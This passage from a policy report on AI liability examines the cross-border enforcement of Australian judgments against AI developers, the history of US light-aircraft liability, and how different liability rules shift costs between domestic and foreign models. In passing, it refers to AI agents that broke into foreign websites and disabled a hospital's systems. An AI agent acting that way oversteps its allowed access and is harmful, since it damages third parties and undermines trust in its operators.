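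### Taking an Australian judgment to California

If the Australian assets were too small, the victim would take the judgment to OpenAI's home state, California. No treaty requires American courts to enforce Australian judgments, and the US Constitution requires states to honour each other's judgments but not those of foreign countries. Most states have instead passed one of two uniform acts, model statutes from 1962 and 2005.

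California uses the 2005 version. The victim files a lawsuit and shows that the judgment is for a sum of money and is final and enforceable in Australia. The judge does not retry the case and must recognise the judgment unless an exception applies. The judge must refuse if the foreign country's courts are not impartial or lacked jurisdiction over the defendant, and may refuse for several other reasons, including fraud, late notice of the lawsuit or conflict with public policy. Once recognised, the judgment is as enforceable as a Californian one. California does not require reciprocity, which Americans usually have to establish to enforce a judgment in China.

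Fraud can prevent the enforcement of even a very large judgment. Ecuador's courts ordered the American oil company Chevron to pay about $9.5 billion for pollution, but Chevron had almost no assets there to seize. In 2014 a federal judge in New York found that the plaintiffs' lawyer had obtained the judgment corruptly, and barred its enforcement in the United States.

Jurisdiction is likely to be the hardest exception for a victim of an AI agent. The act lists several sufficient grounds for jurisdiction, such as the defendant's consent or its decision to defend the case on the merits. A local office counts only if the claim arises from business done through it, so an office in Sydney would not help with an agent run from America. Judges can accept other grounds, but they commonly ask whether the foreign court's jurisdiction would meet American standards. A Californian court may therefore reject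 jurisdiction that an Australian court based on damage in Australia.

A pollution case, *Pakootas v. Teck Cominco Metals* (2018), gives the victim some support. The Ninth Circuit found jurisdiction over a Canadian smelter that had dumped waste into a river a few miles upstream of Washington State. The company argued that it had aimed only at the river, but it knew the river flowed into Washington. OpenAI could reply that it didn't know where its agent would go. That reply would be less convincing if OpenAI had let an agent search foreign websites after earlier agents had broken into some.

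The victim could avoid the problem by suing OpenAI in California from the start. OpenAI might ask the judge to dismiss the case on the ground that Australia is a more convenient place to hear it. American judges often grant such requests only if the defendant accepts the foreign court's jurisdiction, and that acceptance would remove the main obstacle to recognising a later Australian judgment.

### Damages, fines and penalties

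The uniform acts exclude judgments for taxes, fines and other penalties, such as Clearview's fines in Europe. A fine serves a government's public policy, and one country has no duty to carry out another's policy. To decide whether a law was penal, the Supreme Court asked in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) whether its purpose was to punish an offence against the public or to give a remedy to an injured person.

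An award's name does not determine whether it is a fine or penalty under California's act. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), a French court had ordered a San Francisco art publisher to pay €2 million for repeatedly infringing the copyright in photographs of Picasso's works, partly to force the publisher to obey an earlier order. The Ninth Circuit held that the award was not a fine or penalty because it went to the copyright owner and protected a private right.

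The table shows how these rules would apply to money an Australian court might order OpenAI to pay, assuming the court's jurisdiction meets American standards.

| Australian order | Would California enforce it? | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for an injured patient | Yes, unless another exception applies | Established |
| Damages for Services Australia's repair costs | Probably, since they compensate a loss | Inferred from *Huntington* |
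| Penalty imposed under the planned AI standards | No | Established for fines generally |
| Damages for defamation | Only if a special test is met | Established by a 2010 federal law |

The last row would have mattered to the mayor, because a judgment he won in Australia might have been hard to enforce in California. The SPEECH Act of 2010 bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too.

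Enforcing Australia's planned penalties will depend on OpenAI's Australian assets and its wish to keep selling there. These may well be enough to make a company with many Australian customers pay.

### A developer whose home courts refuse

Indonesian courts generally don't enforce foreign judgments. An Australian who won against a developer with all its assets in Indonesia would have to sue again there and could use the Australian judgment only as evidence.

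In a hypothetical case, patients of the hospital in the earlier example bring a $20 million claim against a developer that is either Californian or based in a country whose courts refuse to enforce the judgment. In both cases, the patients have a 90% chance of establishing jurisdiction in Australia and, if they do, a 50% chance of winning. They could expect to collect 80% of the judgment from the Californian developer, but only 5% from the other.

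| Developer | Expected payment | Value to the developer of cutting the risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Californian | $7.2 million | $72,000 |
| Home courts refuse | $450,000 | $4,500 |
| Home courts refuse, but Australian customers owe it $3 million | $1.35 million | $13,500 |

If stronger containment of the agent costs $50,000 and cuts the risk by that much, only the Californian developer has a financial reason to buy it. Either developer could cause the harm without doing any business in Australia.

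The victim's government could also complain to the developer's government. In the 1920s, fumes from the same Canadian smelter damaged farms in Washington State. The farmers were unlikely to get a remedy in court, so the two governments agreed to arbitrate, and Canada eventually paid the United States $428,000. But Canada had consented to the arbitration, and a government protecting its AI industry could refuse.

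All of this assumes that the victim knows whose agent did the damage. Services Australia appears to have found out only because OpenAI told it, almost three months late. A developer that expects an Australian judgment to be enforced against its assets has a reason not to disclose the damage. Mandatory reporting could offset that incentive if the developer does business in Australia. If it doesn't, Australia would have to trace the agent itself.

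## American light aircraft and whether domestic firms alone bear the cost

If an American developer has to pay for accidents and a foreign one escapes, the American firm may lose customers without anyone becoming safer. That worry depends on four premises:

1. Foreign developers will not pay for the harm their models do.
2. Nobody in the victim's country will pay in their place.
3. The payments are large enough to change what domestic developers charge or offer.
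4. Buyers will respond by switching to foreign models.

In the 1980s, American makers of small aircraft also blamed lawsuits for the collapse of their sales and said foreign competitors carried less of the burden. Congress limited the lawsuits in 1994, so economists can compare the industry before and after.

### From 17,811 aircraft a year to 928

| Year | Aircraft shipped by American makers |
|---|---|
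| 1966 | Nearly 16,000 |
| 1970 | Under 8,000 |
| 1978 | 17,811 |
| 1983 | 2,691 |
| 1994 | 928 |
| 2000 | 2,816 |

These figures cover general aviation, which is roughly all civil flying outside the airlines. They come from *General Aviation* (2001) by GAO, Congress's auditors; the Aerospace Industries Association's *US Private Business and Light Transport*; and Tarry and Truitt's *Rhetoric and Reality* (1995).

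Liability costs rose as sales fell. A study for the manufacturers' association, cited by GAO, found that claims and legal defence cost the industry $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. In 1987 the three main makers of single-engine planes, Beech, Cessna and Piper, put their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 for every aircraft they built. The average new single-engine plane sold for nearly $112,000 in 1990.

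Tarry and Truitt explain how the companies arrived at such a high figure. Suppose a maker has 100,000 planes in service, builds 200 planes a year and pays $20 million a year for insurance. Dividing $20 million by 200 gives $100,000 for each new plane, but most of the money covers planes the company sold years ago. The cost per plane in service is only $200. At that rate, a newcomer that also builds 200 planes a year but has only 1,000 in service would pay $200,000 a year, or $1,000 for each new plane.

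A foreign maker could have much lower liability costs than an established American one because it had few old planes in the United States, even though it faced the same courts when it sold there. A new American company had the same advantage.

Manufacturers also continued to face claims over planes they had already built, even after they stopped production. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits for the next eight years, according to *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005). Stopping production spared it only the future claims over planes it would otherwise have built. Its chairman still called unlimited exposure to litigation the "sole reason" for closing the production lines.

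The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. About nine-tenths of the fall in sales had happened by 1983, three years before liability costs reached $210 million. In 1984 the Aerospace Industries Association blamed inflation, high interest rates and the recession of 1981–82, and did not mention liability in its summary. Tarry and Truitt also say that makers built too many planes in the late 1970s. Dealers bought planes to resell as prices rose, and flight schools ordered more because veterans expected to lose their subsidised lessons. Fuel prices then jumped, and buyers could choose from thousands of nearly new used planes. Sales had also halved before, between 1966 and 1970. Tarry and Truitt conclude that liability was not "the sole or even the most important cause", though it made the slump deeper and perhaps longer.

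### Where the buyers went

American firms built 92% of the world's general aviation aircraft in 1980, according to the National Academies' *The Present Environment*. France came second, with 591 aircraft in 1979, and no foreign maker seriously challenged the Americans in small piston planes.

General aviation imports grew, and the US trade balance in the sector went from a surplus of $340 million in 1978 to deficits of $200 million in 1981 and $800 million in 1992. But the National Academies trace the 1981 deficit to turboprop transports, which are larger planes that regional airlines use. Foreign governments subsidised many of the manufacturers and a strong dollar made imports cheap, and both advantages were unrelated to American tort law.

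Many people who wanted a small plane kept an old one or built one from a kit. From 1989 to 1992, Americans registered more new single-engine kit planes than factory-built ones. Kit planes are a closer parallel to AI than the imports are. Someone who assembles a plane at home does much of the manufacturer's work, so an injured passenger can hold a manufacturer responsible for less. People harmed by a company that downloads open weights and runs the model itself are in much the same position when they try to sue the developer.

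Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, attribute a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft to rising liability costs. They estimate that the resulting older fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Homebuilt planes, another substitute for new aircraft, also had higher accident rates. If Tarry and Truitt are right that other factors caused most of the fall in sales, liability caused only some of the extra accidents.

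### What happened after 1994

The U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* bars most lawsuits against the maker of a small aircraft once the aircraft is more than 18 years old. A new part gets its own 18-year period. People who were not on board, such as someone on the ground, can still sue, as can victims of a maker that knowingly hid a safety problem from the regulator.

Cessna reopened its single-engine lines in 1996. By 2000 American shipments of piston aircraft had risen nearly fourfold, and the experts GAO consulted gave the Act more credit than any other factor. But the economy was also booming, and state and local governments had offered Cessna free land, tax relief and $20 million in cash. Total shipments in 2000 were still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. The average price of a new piston aircraft rose by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999, partly because makers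 were selling more advanced models.

Aircraft deliveries depend heavily on the economy. Even with the Act fully in force, worldwide deliveries of piston aircraft fell by 68% between 2007 and 2011, according to the manufacturers' association, GAMA.

AVweb's *GARA* points out that the Act gave new companies no immediate help because they had no aircraft older than 18 years. Two American firms, Cirrus and Lancair, entered the market anyway, so full liability for new planes was evidently tolerable. A Chinese state-owned company bought Cirrus in 2011 and kept making its planes in Minnesota, where American victims can easily sue it.

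In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) tested whether liability makes customers careless by comparing aircraft before and after they passed the 18-year limit. Once owners could no longer sue the maker, they flew less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. In the published version of the study, the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on Tabarrok's blog, Marginal Revolution.

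This is good evidence about pilots, who control much of the risk and suffer from their own mistakes. We can learn little from it about someone who is defamed by somebody else's chatbot or whose hospital is disabled by an AI agent. The method also doesn't measure whether liability makes manufacturers more careful, which is its main purpose, because manufacturers had settled the designs of the planes being compared at least 18 years earlier.

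### A developer that moves abroad but keeps its customers

Foreign AI developers with no customers or assets in the victim's country mostly avoid paying, but MiniMax, which has paying users there, appeared in court. Legislators can choose whether someone local pays in place of an absent developer, and the AI LEAD Act, the ARCH Act and the EU's directive each have different rules on this.

An American developer can't gain much by moving abroad. Courts usually apply the law of the place where the victim was hurt or the place most closely connected to the injury. The EU's Rome II regulation also starts from the law of the country where the damage occurs. If OpenAI moved its headquarters to Singapore, a Texan could still sue it under Texas law, and a Frenchman could sue it under the same French rules that apply to Mistral.

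Moving abroad would make a judgment against a developer harder to collect, but a court could still seize money that American customers owed the company. Moving also would not cancel claims over models the developer had already released, just as closing a factory did not cancel claims over planes Cessna had already sold. A developer could escape liability more completely by giving up American customers, but that would cost far more than most lawsuits.

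Companies are more likely to keep a product out of a market than to leave their home country. In 2024 Meta kept its headquarters in California but withheld its new multimodal models from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation there.

### Settlements, insurance cover and revenue

The largest known payment by an AI developer is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in September 2025. Anthropic had just reported sales at an annual rate of more than $5 billion, so the settlement came to about 30% of a year's revenue. Five months later the rate was $14 billion, and the same payment would have been 11% of a year's revenue. But this was a single settlement over pirated books, so it is a poor guide to the yearly cost of injuries.

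OpenAI's insurance for emerging AI risks reportedly pays up to $300 million, a little over 2% of its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. The premium is presumably much smaller.

The aircraft makers' costs were far higher. Their $210 million in 1986 equals about 14% of the industry's 1983 sales of $1.47 billion. The same share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $1.8 billion, due every year. No AI developer has reported paying that much for injuries. Strict liability or a single disaster could raise developers' costs, but the lawsuits so far do not put American developers anywhere near Cessna's position.

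AI developers also have fewer years of past products to be liable for. A company that runs its own chatbot can switch off an old model, whereas Cessna had no way to recall planes it built in the 1940s. Developers of open-weight models are more exposed to claims over old products, since people may run their copies for years. The ARCH Act's five-year limit on liability for open-weight models would reduce that exposure, as the 18-year limit did for Cessna.

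Average liability costs can understate the burden on a single product. *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment* (Peterman, 1994) describes an aircraft engine line whose outside legal costs and losses averaged 51% of its engineering spending from 1982 to 1992. A startup with a medical chatbot could face a similar burden, while OpenAI might barely notice the cost.

Liability can also make a product less useful without raising its price. Some aircraft manuals explained how a pilot with no instrument training could keep control after flying into cloud by mistake. Peterman writes that manufacturers removed this advice after lawyers argued that it encouraged pilots to fly in cloud. An American developer might stop its chatbot from answering medical questions that a foreign chatbot still answers. Users would notice the missing answers sooner than a small rise in price.

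### Price, quality and indemnities

Price already draws some American companies to Chinese models. For the Ohio retailer in the earlier example, the Chinese model cost a third as much as the American one before counting liability. A buyer who has turned down a discount of two-thirds is unlikely to switch if the American price rises by a few per cent. Liability matters more to buyers who have only a slight preference.

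Some evidence suggests that business customers tend to stay with their AI vendor. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, reported in mid-2025 that only 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed model vendors in the previous year. Most had moved to a newer model from the same vendor, and they cared more about performance than price. The survey is old by the standards of AI, and Chinese models have improved since.

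Vendors also compete by offering indemnities, which are promises to cover customers' legal losses. In September 2023 Microsoft offered to defend business users of its Copilot assistants against copyright suits and pay any damages, provided they had kept its safety filters on. It said customers had been asking about the risk. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announced similar offers by the end of the year.

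These offers show that some buyers care about who pays, but not how much extra they would spend for that protection. They also cover intellectual property claims, not injuries. A company that runs a model with freely available weights, as Airbnb does, has no vendor's promise to rely on.

If the law made deployers pay for absent developers, an indemnity for injuries would become more valuable to them. A rich American developer that is liable anyway automatically gives its customers this protection, because victims can collect from the developer. Its liability, which is supposed to drive customers away, would then give them a reason to stay with it.

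Foreign developers could also offer indemnities, at least to paying customers, and the contracts could send disputes to arbitration. China and the United States both belong to the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. An American company might collect from Alibaba in China on an arbitration award when it could not collect on an American judgment. An injured person who has no contract with Alibaba can't use this route.

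### The price gap under four rules

Suppose that every $100 of spending on an AI model leads, on average, to $10 of harm for which the law makes the developer liable. The American and foreign models are equally dangerous and cost the same before liability. All liability costs reach the buyer. The other assumptions, also invented, are:

- Victims collect everything from the American developer but only a tenth from the foreign one.
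- If deployers have to stand in, victims of the foreign model collect 80%, because some deployers have too little money.
- If an importer or representative has to pay, they collect half, because many representatives are small firms.
- If the law requires insurance, it covers $6 of the $10, and victims collect the rest from each developer at the usual rate.

| Who pays | Added to the American model | Added to the foreign model | Gap | Foreign models that escape |
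|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only developers | $10 | $1 | $9 | Most models from developers without local assets |
| Deployers stand in | $10 | $8 | $2 | Chatbots that people use directly |
| Local importer or representative | $10 | $5 | $5 | Models whose developer has neither |
| Insurance required for sale | $10 | $6.40 | $3.60 | Free weights, and websites that ignore the rule |

The gap returns to $9 for a foreign model that escapes. A legislature could cover more models by combining the rules, for example making deployers liable for free weights and requiring insurance for paid chatbots.

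The gap in each row is also the amount that the foreign model's victims fail to collect. If only developers pay, the American developer is at a $9 disadvantage because the foreign model's victims bear $9 of their own losses. A legislature can narrow the gap by making more people liable for the foreign model's harms. It can also remove the gap by exempting everyone from liability, but then the American model's victims lose $10 as well.

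### The case for sparing domestic developers

The best argument for an exemption is that liability may fail to protect even the victims. If customers leave an American developer that tests its models carefully for a foreign one that doesn't, there will be more accidents and less compensation. Nelson and Drews found something like this in aviation, where people flew older planes and built their own. Every rule in the table leaves out some foreign models, and a business that wants to avoid liability can look for them.

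American AI developers also face much stronger foreign competitors than Cessna did. France built 591 aircraft in a year when American makers sold nearly 18,000, whereas Chinese models now account for a large share of open-weight downloads. Customers can switch to a Chinese model in an afternoon. An industry that loses its customers may not get them back, as American aircraft makers found even after Congress gave them what they had asked for.

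This argument is strong against a rule that makes only developers pay, such as the ARCH Act. It is much weaker if deployers or insurers also have to pay for harm caused by foreign models, because buyers then save little by switching to one.

### The Beech Bonanza and the cost to victims

The best argument for liability is that the harm costs somebody money with or without it, and a manufacturer that doesn't pay for the harm has less reason to prevent it. Tarry and Truitt give the example of the V-tail Bonanza, a popular Beech plane with two slanted tail surfaces instead of the usual three. About 250 of them broke up in the air, killing more than 500 people. A version with an ordinary tail broke up less than a twentieth as often.

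In 1956, a federal investigator recommended redesigning Beech's V-tail. Two years later, an internal Beech study found that an ordinary tail would add about $1,047 to the cost of building each plane. Across the roughly 10,000 planes Beech sold, that comes to about $10.5 million, or $21,000 for each person who died. Beech kept the V-tail, which customers liked, and blamed the pilots.

Joseph Beyer died in 1979 when a Beech Bonanza built in 1956 broke up in flight over Alabama. Beech had won every earlier case over the Bonanza's tail, but Beyer's family won in court in 1985, and the company then strengthened the design. Liability worked very slowly here, but neither buyers nor the regulator had forced a change in almost 30 years.

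Beyer's plane was 23 years old, so under the 1994 Act his family would have had to prove that Beech had hidden the defect from the regulator. A person hit by the wreckage on the ground could have sued without proving that. Congress had reduced manufacturers' liability mainly by limiting the claims of people who chose to fly.

A similar compromise for AI would limit claims by businesses that choose a model but preserve claims by strangers the model injures. It would lower an American developer's costs, but a foreign developer would still have a cost advantage whenever a stranger injured by its model couldn't collect from it.
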